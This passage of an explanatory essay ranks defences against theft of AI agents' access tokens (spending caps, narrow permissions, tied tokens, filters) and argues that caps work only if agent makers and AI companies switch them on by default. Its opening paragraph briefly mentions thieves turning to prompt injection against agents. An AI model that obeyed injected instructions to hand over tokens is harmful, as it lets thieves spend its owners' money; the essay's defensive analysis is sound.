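Caps and narrow permissions rank first because they cut the thief's income in all the cases above, although losing usable tokens hurt him more in the original case. Tied tokens rank second because nearly all known theft involves copying, but filters would overtake them if thieves took up injection. Tied tokens are the least available of these defences, since so far they cover some browser sessions but not agents' own files.

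### Why the default setting matters

Ruth's $40 cap costs the thief $160 if he gets her token. But he can't tell in advance who has a cap, so hers doesn't stop him from buying the logs. In the example, his profit disappears only when seven in eight of the people whose tokens he buys have a cap. Few owners will look for the setting, so caps will become that common only if agent makers and AI companies switch them on for everyone.

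The companies have mixed reasons to do so. Anthropic made its filter the default on several of its paid plans and stopped charging those customers for the extra computing it uses. A cap is less attractive to the companies because it also interrupts customers who want to spend more. Victims usually pay for stolen use, so the company that could set a cap loses the least when there isn't one. If AI companies had to refund stolen use, as banks refund fraudulent transfers, they would have a much stronger reason to limit it.
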